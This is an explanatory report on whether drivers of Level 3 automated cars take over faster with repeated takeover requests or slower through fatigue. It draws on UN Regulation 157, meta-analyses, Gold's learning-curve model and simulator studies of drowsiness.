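# Do drivers respond faster or slower after repeated takeover requests in Level 3 automated vehicles?

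## What a takeover request is and how the response is timed

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as motorway traffic in decent weather, and hands control back to its driver when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. The signal that starts the handover is called a takeover request, though regulations and papers also use "transition demand" and "request to intervene". Regular users will receive many of these requests, so whether their responses get faster or slower with repetition matters for safety.

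In driving simulators, drivers usually respond faster to the second takeover request than to the first. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that the second response was 1.00 second faster on average. It is much less certain how response times change over a long, dull drive or over months of use on real roads, and there are reasons to expect some drivers to slow down.

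### A driver who may look away

The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in at once if something goes wrong. UN Regulation No. 171 puts driver assistance systems at this level because they perform only parts of the driving task.

At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or play a game. But the driver is still the car's fallback and must stay in the seat, awake and able to drive within seconds. A Level 4 car does not need this fallback because it can bring itself to a safe stop. In the drafting of new UN rules, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) makes the same distinction between features that rely on a "fallback user" and features that do not, even if a person is sitting in the vehicle. The European Union's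 rules for fully automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, accordingly exempt these vehicles from monitoring whether a driver is available.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for cars that hand back control in this way. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h; the text in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty list names 57 parties to the regulation, which do not include the United States or China.

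The regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough for a safe handover. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving throughout the request, which must include a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins. The request must escalate within 4 seconds, and from then on it must include a vibration or some other signal the driver can feel.

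If the driver still does nothing, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has failed severely.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver does not react to a warning within 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. So a driver may receive requests that are unrelated to the road ahead.

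These timings still hold in December 2026. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the four supplements since the 2023 text cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, not the timing of requests. A larger change began in June 2026, when a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new rules. Governments have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) sent them notice of the new regulation, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

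### One takeover, step by step

For example, a driver on a motorway might be reading on a tablet when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane ahead and the car sounds a takeover request. She hears it, looks up, puts the tablet down, and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. She also has to take in the stopped vehicle and the traffic beside her, work out what is about to happen, choose between braking and changing lanes, and carry out that choice.

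*What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) proposes a model in which drivers move their hands and feet back to the controls while they perceive and interpret the scene. These processes can overlap because they do not compete for the same mental or physical resources. Drivers need some understanding of the scene before they can choose a response, and they cannot act deliberately until they have chosen and their hands or feet are in place. The response time therefore depends roughly on whichever takes longer, returning to the controls or understanding the scene and choosing a response.

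Zeeb and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that drivers typically first glanced at the road in under a second, had their hands on the wheel in 1.5 to 1.8 seconds and had a foot on the brake in about 1.5 seconds. Mean takeover times in the same literature ranged from 2.1 to 4.1 seconds, so drivers are usually in position to steer or brake well before they do so.

Zeeb and colleagues also concluded from their own experiment that takeover time depends mainly on thinking rather than movement. They analysed 89 people in a moving-base simulator at Daimler, the carmaker, who worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove. They grouped the drivers by risk, based on how they divided their gaze between the task and the road. In an emergency, the high-risk group reacted late and more often inappropriately, but all the groups got their hands and feet into position equally quickly.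 Because the groups reflected the drivers' own gaze habits, they may have differed in other ways too, but the equal movement times are hard to reconcile with slow movement causing the late reactions.

If that is right, repetition can speed up noticing, understanding and choosing more than it can speed up reaching. In the experiment, each driver received two relaxed requests, with 12 seconds to spare, before the emergency. The researchers included these to familiarise drivers with the system and left them out of the analysis. The published times therefore describe each driver's third response, which matters when comparing first responses with later ones.

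### Where the clock stops

Researchers agree that timing starts when the takeover request begins, but they agree much less on when it should stop. The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret that endpoint in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver physically re-engages, for instance by putting hands on the wheel or pressing a button. Others stop at the first conscious steering or braking input. The review uses the second definition, and so does this report unless a study defines takeover time differently.

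Steering and braking data don't show whether an input was conscious, so researchers set a threshold large enough to exclude an accidental nudge. The usual threshold is 2 degrees of steering wheel angle or 10% of brake pedal travel, whichever comes first, but studies vary widely. A 2021 review of 71 papers by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. Of these papers, 30 measured the time until the automation switched off, 25 the time until the first manoeuvre, and 14 the time until the driver's hands or feet returned to the controls. The same term can also refer to different measures. One team's "reaction time" ended at the start of a manoeuvre, and another's ended when the driver's hands were on the wheel.

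An invented timeline for the driver with the tablet shows how much this matters.

| Time after the request | What happens | Measure that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The request sounds | |
| 0.8 s | Her eyes reach the road | Gaze time |
| 1.6 s | Her hands take the wheel | Hands-on time |
| 2.5 s | She decides to change lanes | None, since no sensor detects it |
| 2.7 s | The wheel passes 0.25 degrees | Takeover time, lowest threshold |
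| 2.9 s | The wheel passes 2 degrees | Takeover time, usual threshold |
| 3.3 s | The wheel passes 10 degrees | Takeover time, highest threshold |

A study that times hands on the wheel would correctly record 1.6 seconds for this driver, and one that times the first input would correctly record 2.9. If at her next request she reaches for the wheel no faster but understands the scene 0.8 seconds sooner, the first study would find no effect of repetition, and the second would find a large one.

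The legal handover does not coincide exactly with either measure. Regulation 157 lets the car switch off its automation once the driver has taken hold of the wheel in response to the request and the system has confirmed that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking mainly at the road or mirrors. She could therefore be legally in charge at around 1.6 seconds and not steer for another second or more.

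### How widely the times vary

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover times from experiments with 4,556 participants. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each is the mean or median for a group of drivers under one experimental condition, so individual drivers' times must have varied more widely.

The extremes depend a lot on what the experimenters asked drivers to do. The figure of almost 20 seconds came from a study that used a 60-second countdown as its request, so drivers had little reason to hurry. Drivers given more time generally respond more slowly. The collection also includes some Level 2 systems, which averaged 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for Level 3 and above, and it counts pressing a button as a takeover, as well as braking and steering. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and response times outside the laboratory can be quite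 different. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

So the mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how long any particular driver will need. This would be true even if every experiment had used the same method, because takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer. Response times can't fall below zero, but they have hardly any upper limit when a driver is distracted. The slow responses pull the mean above the typical response. In the 14 studies for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median.

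Suppose that nine drivers out of ten take 2.2 seconds to respond and the tenth takes 7.4. If the car allows 5 seconds before it reaches the hazard, one driver in ten runs out of time, even though the mean response time is only 2.72 seconds. This is why Liang and colleagues warn against designing time budgets around averages, and why the slowest responders matter more for safety than the mean does.

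The skew also complicates any claim that practice makes drivers faster. If the mean falls by half a second between the first request and the second, all ten drivers could have improved a little, or one could have gone from 7.4 seconds to 2.4 while the other nine stayed the same. The second case would matter far more on the road, but the mean alone can't distinguish the two. The mean does give some information about the spread. Across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, conditions with slower mean responses also tended to have larger standard deviations (a correlation of 0.82).

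### Three meanings of "repeated"

"Repeated takeover requests" can refer to reminders within a single takeover. For example, Regulation 157 requires the request to escalate after 4 seconds, so the tone grows more insistent or the seat begins to vibrate. A driver who acts at 2.9 seconds never encounters this escalation. This report does not cover whether such reminders help, which is a question about signal design.

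The phrase can also mean several separate requests in one drive, where the driver takes over each time and then switches the automation back on. Simulator experiments mostly study this kind because it fits into one laboratory visit. Or it can mean requests spread over days or months, as an owner would experience them, with sleep and ordinary driving in between. Both belong to the question, but evidence about one may not apply to the other. A driver can still be alert for another request ten minutes after the last one but not a week later, and a driver tired by an hour of monotony can be fresh again the next morning.

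Some published averages, such as the 1.00-second improvement that Zhang and colleagues reported, combine experiments in which drivers took over twice in the same session with experiments in which they met the same scenario again in a second session.

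## The case that drivers respond faster with practice

On this view, a driver responds slowly to her first takeover request because she has so much to work out, and she is better prepared for each later one. At first, she may never have heard the alert, doesn't know how many seconds the car will give her, and has never had to find somewhere to put a tablet in a hurry. After one takeover she knows all of this, and after several she may recognise a blocked lane almost as soon as she looks up.

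By the later takeover requests, drivers have had more time to get bored or tired. If they still respond faster, practice must more than offset any slowing this causes, and its true effect could be larger than the gain researchers measure.

### From the first request to the second

The best-known evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that drivers took over 1.00 second faster on average the second time than the first. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as a long time budget and a short one, or a first takeover and a second. For each pair, they subtracted one mean takeover time from the other, then averaged the differences across experiments. This reduces the problem that laboratories use different criteria for when a driver has taken over. A team with an unusually low steering threshold applies it to both takeovers,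 so its effect mostly cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues counted any average difference of one second as a strong effect. Using a handheld device slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds, and a visual task that left the hands free slowed them by 0.29 seconds. A single earlier takeover therefore speeds drivers up by more than three times as much as a hands-free visual task slows them down.

The figure rests on only 6 to 17 of the 129 studies, though, because most experiments did not report first and second responses separately. No comparison in this part of the analysis used more than 17 studies. There must have been at least six because the result was statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues' test cannot reach significance with fewer. If repetition made no difference, each study would be equally likely to find faster or slower second responses. Five studies would then all agree by chance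 6% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off, and six would do so 3% of the time.

The same test limits how much the studies can have disagreed. If there were only six studies, all of them must have found faster second responses. If there were 17, as many as seven could have found slower ones, provided that those seven had the smallest differences. So the test supports a general tendency to speed up, but it doesn't establish that drivers sped up in every experiment or by a similar amount.

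The average also gives every study equal weight, whether it had 20 participants or more than 100. Zhang and colleagues chose this to stop a few large studies from dominating, but it means that small studies, whose results vary more by chance, can move the average as far as large ones. One or two small experiments with very slow first responses could account for a good part of the full second.

Only one of the three methods in the meta-analysis, the comparison within experiments, tested the effect of earlier takeover experience, although the abstract lists it among the findings of all three. The other two methods related takeover times to 18 variables across all the studies, and the number of earlier takeovers was not one of them. This doesn't undermine the 1.00-second figure, since comparing the same drivers within an experiment is the better method for this question.

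The estimated gain of 1.00 seconds may also be too low. Researchers usually left drivers who did not respond out of the mean, which makes the mean response look faster than it should. If more drivers fail to respond to the first request than to the second, leaving them out lowers the first mean more, and the real gain is larger than 1.00 seconds.

Practice probably also lowers the overall mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers went through several conditions, so many of the averaged responses came from people who had already taken over at least once. Zhang and colleagues therefore urge caution in interpreting results from repeated trials. A new owner's first response is likely to be slower than the mean.

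### How often researchers find the effect

A second, broader review reached a similar conclusion. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) covered 83 articles on takeovers from Level 2, 3 or 4 automation and reported effects of repetition in nearly every study. It listed repetition as one of four factors that significantly influence takeover time, along with the time budget, handheld tasks and silent failures, in which the automation fails without issuing a request.

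McDonald and colleagues ranked repetition as the strongest influence among driver characteristics, ahead of age, trust, fatigue and alcohol. Its effect was larger and more consistent than the others, but the ranking also partly reflects how unsettled the other evidence was. Studies disagreed about the effects of age and trust, the results on fatigue were inconclusive, and the evidence on alcohol came from a single experiment.

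The consistency fits with older research on manual driving. McDonald and colleagues cite experiments from 2002 and 2013 in which drivers also responded differently after experiencing an emergency. If practice speeds up emergency braking in manual driving, it probably affects takeovers too.

The review does not add a fully independent estimate. It reports that drivers responded 1.1 seconds faster at the second takeover than at the first, but this figure comes from a 2018 version of the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. McDonald and colleagues did not calculate their own average for repetition. They judged the overall direction of many results, and noted that researchers still needed to find out how the effect extends beyond one repetition.

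A 2017 experiment by Forster, Naujoks and colleagues helps to explain why the first response is slow. Some drivers got a generic alert, and others got the same kind of alert plus information about the situation or what to do. Between the first takeover and the second, the drivers with the generic alert improved more, both in getting their hands to the wheel and in switching off the automation. This is probably because the more informative alert had already told the other drivers some of what they would otherwise have had to learn from experience. If so, drivers should improve less with practice when the first alert is informative, because they start out faster.

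Experience with driver assistance outside the laboratory also seems to affect how drivers respond. A 2017 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, also in the review, found that people who had used systems such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, differed from those who had not in how quickly they looked up and how much they learned from repetition. Participants in all these experiments were new to Level 3, since the studies predate the international rules that first allowed such cars. Someone who has driven a Level 2 car for years may respond differently to the first requests.

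### A learning curve from 753 takeovers

Researchers need a model that covers longer series to show how drivers respond to a fifth takeover request, because comparing the first two responses isn't enough. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, built one from 753 takeovers in driving simulators. They used regression, which estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers a result. Their factors were the time budget, traffic density, the non-driving task, repetition, the lane and the driver's age.

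Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, a doctoral thesis that also analysed 753 takeovers, sets out the equation in full. The takeovers came from six experiments, which varied such things as the time budget, the traffic, the driver's task and the driver's age. Gold timed the responses with the usual steering and braking thresholds. The fitted equation is:

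takeover time = 1.826 + 0.378 × time budget − 0.168 × (lane − 2.030)² − 0.005 × (traffic density − 15.801)² − 0.630 × ln(repetition) + 0.000209 × (age − 47.616)²

Times are in seconds, lanes are numbered from 1 on the right to 3 on the left, and traffic density is in vehicles per kilometre. The squared terms allow response time to be longest or shortest in the middle of a factor's range. For example, drivers responded most slowly in medium traffic, at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Gold suggests that drivers find it hardest to decide whether they can change lanes at this density. Gold dropped how demanding the driver's task was and whether it took the driver's eyes off the road from the equation because neither made a significant difference.

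The repetition term uses the natural logarithm (ln) of the number of requests. It is zero at the first request, because ln 1 = 0, and then grows more and more slowly. Each doubling of the number of requests adds 0.693 to the logarithm, which shortens the response time by 0.630 × 0.693, or 0.44 seconds. The driver responds 0.44 seconds faster to the second request than to the first, and another 0.44 seconds faster by the fourth.

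For a 40-year-old in the middle lane of an empty motorway, with a time budget of 7 seconds, the predicted first response time is 3.24 seconds. The starting value is 1.83 seconds, the time budget adds 2.65, the empty road subtracts 1.25, and the age and lane terms are close to zero. The repetition term is then used to predict the next four response times.

| Request | Predicted takeover time | Saved since the previous request |
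|---|---|---|
| First | 3.24 s | |
| Second | 2.80 s | 0.44 s |
| Third | 2.54 s | 0.26 s |
| Fourth | 2.36 s | 0.18 s |
| Fifth | 2.22 s | 0.14 s |

This driver needs five requests to respond a full second faster, a gain that Zhang and colleagues found after one. Random variation in Gold's data is unlikely to explain the difference. Before Gold removed the factors that made no difference, the repetition coefficient was 0.588 with a standard error of 0.075. That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.31 to 0.51 seconds for each doubling, and even the top of that range is about half the gain in the meta-analysis.

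Differences between the two sets of experiments could account for this. All of Gold's drivers faced an obstacle in their lane, mostly with 5 to 8 seconds to avoid it, so they had reason to hurry even on their first takeover. The meta-analysis also covers less urgent takeovers, in which drivers can take several seconds longer than necessary the first time and so have more room to improve with practice.

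Gold and colleagues checked their models against another 729 takeovers from five other simulator experiments, mostly by unrelated authors, and found that the models predicted takeover time accurately. This is good evidence for the curve, but it supports the whole equation more than the figure of 0.630. The time budget and the traffic each shift the prediction by a second or more as well, so a model can predict takeover times well overall even if it gets the effect of practice wrong.

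That figure is also hard to separate from the effect of the time budget. In the experiment with the longest budget, 7.78 seconds, drivers had extra practice beforehand, so the analysis covered their 9th to 20th takeovers. Longer budgets make drivers slower and practice makes them faster, so a larger estimate for one effect can offset a larger estimate for the other in the regression. Gold warns that both effects may be smaller than estimated and that the time saved by practice needs careful treatment.

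The shape of the curve is also partly an assumption. Gold included a logarithm in the equation from the start, expecting learning to follow that pattern, and then used regression to estimate how steep the curve was. The curve fits the data reasonably well, but other curves that fall quickly and then flatten might have fitted about as well.

The equation also describes practice at only one kind of problem. As Zhang and colleagues point out, all six experiments used the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane. By the fifth request, a driver had dealt with much the same obstacle four times. Response times may not fall as quickly when each request has a different cause, such as an exit, then roadworks, then missing lane markings.

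### How much one driver can expect to gain

Even if the curve is right on average, the equation accounts for only about 35% of the variance in takeover times. Its typical error is 0.87 seconds, about twice the predicted drop in takeover time from the first request to the second. Gold found that differences between drivers were a major source of this variation.

Many drivers could respond more slowly to the second request than to the first without contradicting the learning curve. By a rough calculation, if the errors in a driver's two responses were independent and normally distributed, about 36% of drivers would be slower the second time, even with an average gain of 0.44 seconds. The real share is probably lower, because part of the error comes from people who are consistently fast or slow, and that part cancels out when each driver's two responses are compared.

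Traffic can also hide the gain from practice. The 40-year-old's predicted response time is 3.24 seconds for the first request on an empty road and 3.47 seconds for the fifth in medium traffic of 15 vehicles per kilometre. Practice takes a second off the predicted time, but the traffic adds slightly more than that. An owner who timed her own responses could easily conclude that she was getting slower.

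The curve also helps compare published studies. The 2015 emergency times from Zeeb and colleagues, which Gold used to check the model, are all third responses. According to the equation, a third response is 0.69 seconds faster than a first. If drivers learned as much from the two relaxed requests beforehand as they would have from urgent ones, which is doubtful, they would have been about that much slower had the emergency come first.

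### Why the gains must run out

The two main results can't be combined by assuming that drivers save the meta-analysis's full second with every doubling of the number of requests, because this soon leads to impossible response times. A driver who took 3.7 seconds at the first request would take 2.7 at the second, 1.7 at the fourth and 0.7 at the eighth.

A driver holding a tablet cannot take over in 0.7 seconds. Gold's drivers needed an average of 0.47 seconds just to look away from their task, and in the experiments that Zeeb and colleagues reviewed, drivers took at least 1.5 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. Gold's data suggest a similar limit, with hardly any responses faster than about one second.

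The more modest curve also predicts impossibly short takeover times, but after more requests. With 0.44 seconds saved per doubling, the 40-year-old's predicted time falls to 1 second at about the 35th request and reaches zero at about the 170th. A driver who received one request a day would reach the 170th in less than six months. Gold suggests that takeover times level off after more than 30 repetitions, and describes this as an extrapolation. A logarithm never levels off, so the equation must stop being valid before takeover times level off.

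A more realistic curve would level off at a minimum response time. Suppose a driver can't respond in less than 2.2 seconds in a given situation, and each request cuts the time above that minimum by two-thirds. The table compares this invented curve with the two logarithmic ones, all starting from 3.7 seconds.

| Request | 0.44 s saved per doubling | 1.00 s saved per doubling | Floor at 2.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
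| First | 3.70 s | 3.70 s | 3.70 s |
| Second | 3.26 s | 2.70 s | 2.70 s |
| Third | 3.01 s | 2.12 s | 2.37 s |
| Fourth | 2.83 s | 1.70 s | 2.26 s |
| Fifth | 2.69 s | 1.38 s | 2.22 s |
| Eighth | 2.39 s | 0.70 s | 2.20 s |

The last two columns are identical up to the second request and differ only after it, so an experiment with only two takeovers can't distinguish between them. The 1.00-second figure comes from this kind of experiment. It is compatible with a driver who learns nearly everything from the first request and very little afterwards. That would make the second request safer, but later practice would offer little protection if something else began to slow the driver down.

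### Which part of the response gets shorter

If practice works by making drivers better prepared, it should shorten some parts of the response more than others. Gold's thesis allows a fairly direct test because it includes a model of the time until drivers first looked away from their task, based on the 378 takeovers in which that task was visually demanding. Repetition had no significant effect on this time. The estimated reduction from the first request to the second was about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds for takeover time as a whole.

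In these experiments, practised drivers looked up no sooner, and they saved nearly all of their time after that first glance. Most drivers looked up within about half a second even without practice, which left little time to save there. Gold attributes the improvement to decisions becoming more routine. At the first request, a driver has to work out a suitable manoeuvre from what she knows about cars and traffic. After several similar requests, she can apply a rule, such as changing lanes if the next lane is free and braking if it isn't.

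This fits the conclusion that Zeeb and colleagues drew in 2015, that thinking limits takeover time more than movement does. But practice can also speed up looking and reaching, at least under some conditions. In an experiment that Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf published in 2016, drivers wrote messages, read or watched videos on a mounted screen. McDonald and colleagues report that repetition shortened both the time these drivers needed to get their eyes on the road and the time they needed to get into position to drive.

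Drivers reach for the controls while deciding how to respond, so reaching faster shortens the takeover only if they would otherwise have decided before their hands were ready. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a driver who is eating and may decide how to respond well before finding somewhere to put the food.

Handheld devices can have the same effect, because the driver has to find somewhere to put the device before taking the wheel. In another experiment, Zhang, Wilschut, Willemsen and Martens found that drivers took longer to move their arms from a task to the steering wheel than to notice and process the request, especially when their arms had far to go. A driver holding a phone might therefore save time at the second request simply because she already knows where to put it. Someone reading from a mounted screen has nothing to put down, and would have to save time by understanding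 the road ahead more quickly.

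## The case that fatigue slows the response

By her fifth takeover request, a driver has had more practice than at her first, but she has usually also spent longer sitting with little to do. If the monotony slows her more than the practice speeds her up, she will respond more slowly to the fifth request than to the first.

Experiments clearly show that automated driving tires people, often within half an hour. The evidence that tired drivers take over later is much weaker, except when they are close to falling asleep.

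### Three kinds of tiredness

Passive fatigue comes from monotony and having too little to do. Active fatigue is the exhaustion and stress that follow from a high workload. *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2017) describes active fatigue as the most frequent kind in manual driving. *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer, 2017) points out that automation could reduce active fatigue by leaving the driver less to do, but may promote passive fatigue for the same reason. Sleepiness is the need for sleep. It depends on how long the driver slept and on the time of day, and it doesn't go away when the drive gets interesting.

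The type of fatigue should affect which parts of the takeover are delayed. A bored driver still hears a loud alert and looks up, so passive fatigue should mainly slow her in working out what is happening and choosing what to do. Active fatigue should also affect this stage, because an exhausted driver finds thinking hardest. Sleepiness can delay every stage, including noticing the request, because a driver whose eyes have closed has to wake up first.

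Waking up also takes time. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) deals with Level 4 cars, whose occupants may sleep, and warns that the several seconds typical of studies of distracted drivers are not enough for someone who has to adjust the seat, regain control and recover from sleep. Sleep inertia, a grogginess that can follow waking, may also slow their reactions. A Level 3 driver who nods off could face the same difficulty.

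Experiments rarely isolate one kind of tiredness. Kreuzmair and colleagues wanted to study passive fatigue, but they also kept their participants short of sleep and measured their sleepiness on a scale. Most of the results below therefore concern a mixture of boredom and sleepiness. They provide little evidence about active fatigue, which comes from having too much to do, because the drivers had too little to do.

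### How quickly drivers tire

In 2016, Vogelpohl and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig tested 60 people aged 18 to 87 in a driving simulator. *Tiredness and level 3* (2017), a report from UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, describes the experiment. Half drove manually, and the other half let the car drive and had nothing else to do. Within each half, some had slept normally, while others had slept just under five hours on average and took the test between 8 p.m. and midnight. Every five minutes, trained observers rated how tired each person looked, based on signs such as yawning and long blinks.

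The table shows roughly how long it took for half of each group to become moderately tired.

| | Car drives | Person drives |
|---|---|---|
| Slept normally | 35 minutes | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |
| Short of sleep | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

Automation halved the time it took sleep-deprived people to become tired. It also tired people who had slept well, and after about an hour they looked as tired as the sleep-deprived group. Some participants in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

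Gonçalves, Happee and Bengler (2016), in *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, found that drowsiness could set in even sooner. Their 15 drowsy participants came after lunch, without coffee, and rode along a straight, empty motorway with no scenery. They rated their own drowsiness on a standard scale and took 13 minutes on average to reach the level the researchers had chosen as drowsy. The standard deviation was 9 minutes, so a fixed limit on driving time would be too long for some people and needlessly short for others.

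Drivers also miss more hazards as time passes. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up, 60 drivers had to tell safely stopped vehicles at junctions from dangerously stopped ones, which the automation could not do. Their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

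These vigilance results apply most directly to Level 2 cars and to silent failures, where the driver has to notice the danger without an alert. A takeover request alerts the driver, so she could still respond quickly even after her vigilance has declined.

### Whether tired drivers take over later

Gonçalves and colleagues compared their drowsy participants with 16 others who had been in the automated car for only three minutes. Each person received one request in the test drive, about 5 seconds before reaching an obstacle. The fresh drivers intervened after 1.81 seconds on average and the drowsy drivers after 1.87 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

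The study had too few drivers to rule out a meaningful delay. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect could be anywhere from half a second faster to two-thirds of a second slower. A delay of two-thirds of a second would be larger than the improvement Gold's learning curve predicts between the first request and the second. The researchers also told everyone to watch the road throughout, so even the drowsy participants may have known more about the scene than a Level 3 driver would.

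The drowsy drivers did steer more harshly, with peak sideways acceleration averaging 5.03 m/s², compared with 2.58 m/s² for the fresh drivers. A tired driver may start to act on time but still handle the car badly. This fits the broader review by McDonald and colleagues, who list fatigue among the factors that affect control after the takeover but not among those that significantly affect takeover time.

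Slightly longer drives gave a similar result for takeover time. *How the Duration of Automated Driving Influences Take-Over Performance and Gaze Behavior* (Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues, 2017) compared takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving. Drivers' gaze responses were slower after 20 minutes, but takeover time did not rise significantly. The stages of a takeover overlap, so a somewhat later glance does not necessarily delay the first steering or braking input by the same amount.

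In the doctoral thesis *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Radlmayr (2020) reports a simulator test that also accounted for repetition. Each of 39 drivers took over three times, twice after 5 minutes of automated driving and once after 30, always with a time budget of 7 seconds. Radlmayr varied the order, so the 30-minute stretch came first for some drivers and later for others. Another 18 people drove manually for comparison.

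The 30-minute stretch made drivers drowsier. In the last minute before the request, their eyes were at least 80% closed for about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% after the first 5-minute stretch. But they took over only about 0.16 seconds later after 30 minutes than after 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On an empty road they took over almost 0.4 seconds later after the long stretch, while in traffic they were slightly faster, but this difference between the two roads could also be due to chance.

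Radlmayr suggests that a takeover request rouses drivers enough to offset a mild loss of alertness. Radlmayr also found no significant difference in drowsiness between drivers' first and second 5-minute stretches, and takes this to mean that taking over temporarily wakes people up. The evidence is weak, because average eye closure rose from about 6% of the time in the first stretch to about 10% in the second. If Radlmayr is right, repeated requests partly counteract the fatigue that is supposed to make them dangerous, and a driver who gets a request every ten minutes may stay more alert than one who gets her first after an hour.

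The drivers in Radlmayr's experiment did not get faster with repetition either. Their three requests came at a crash site, at roadworks and at a motorway interchange, and they had practised a takeover beforehand. The result supports the suspicion that practice helps less when each request has a different cause. But the third request came after a total of 40 minutes of automated driving, so fatigue could have cancelled out a gain from practice.

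Vogelpohl and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each driver just one request after the training drive. The request came after 15 to 60 minutes, as heavy rain began. According to UDV, 90% of the tired drivers in the automated car had looked at the road after 1 second, had their hands and feet in place after 3 to 4 seconds and had switched the automation off after 6 to 7. They took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirror and the speedometer.

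Passive fatigue should produce this pattern of a prompt first glance and a late understanding of the scene. It is harder to say how much of the delay tiredness caused, because neither of UDV's comparisons isolates the time it adds for a driver with nothing else to do. The tired drivers glanced at the mirror and speedometer up to 6 seconds later than people who had been driving manually, but the manual drivers had been in control all along and had less to catch up on. UDV also compares the tired drivers with alert drivers who had been absorbed in a demanding task, and finds the two groups about equally slow, except in their first glance at the road.

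These figures also look slow beside averages of around 2 seconds because they give the time by which 90% of drivers had acted. The Braunschweig drivers were under less time pressure too, since the car kept driving until they switched the automation off or 10 seconds had passed. When the car in front braked about 5 seconds after the request, they coped about as well as the manual drivers.

Some older studies did find slower responses after automated driving. Gonçalves and colleagues offer two reasons why their own results differ. Participants in the older studies drove for 35 to 50 minutes, much longer than in their study, and had to notice the critical event without an alert. The missing alert would explain much of the difference, because fatigue slows people who have to discover a danger for themselves, and an alert removes much of that work.

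### Drivers who got faster as they tired

Kreuzmair and colleagues made drivers much sleepier, but they also gave each driver several takeover requests. Their 22 participants had slept 4.3 hours on average, started at 6 a.m. without coffee and rode along a dark, monotonous motorway in a moving simulator for up to two and a half hours. Every three minutes, an observer rated their sleepiness on a scale from 1 (alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), to which the researchers had added a tenth level for drivers who were beginning to fall asleep.

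The first request came early, while the driver was alert. Each later request came when the observer judged that the driver had reached the next stage of fatigue. Half the drivers had to follow a narrowed lane through roadworks, and the others had to change lanes around moving roadworks while another car approached. The table gives the average takeover times.

| Driver's state | Takeovers, both situations | Simple situation | Complex situation |
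|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21 | 1.92 s | 2.97 s |
| Slightly fatigued | 25 | 1.82 s | 2.11 s |
| Fatigued | 31 | 1.51 s | 1.75 s |
| Beginning to fall asleep | 6 | 2.67 s | 3.17 s |

In the first three rows, fatigued drivers responded faster than alert ones, and in the complex situation they took back control 1.22 seconds sooner. But the alert drivers were on their first request of the drive, while the fatigued drivers were on at least their second, usually their third, and had already met the same situation. Kreuzmair and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning, and conclude that they could not measure any harm from fatigue because the two effects overlapped.

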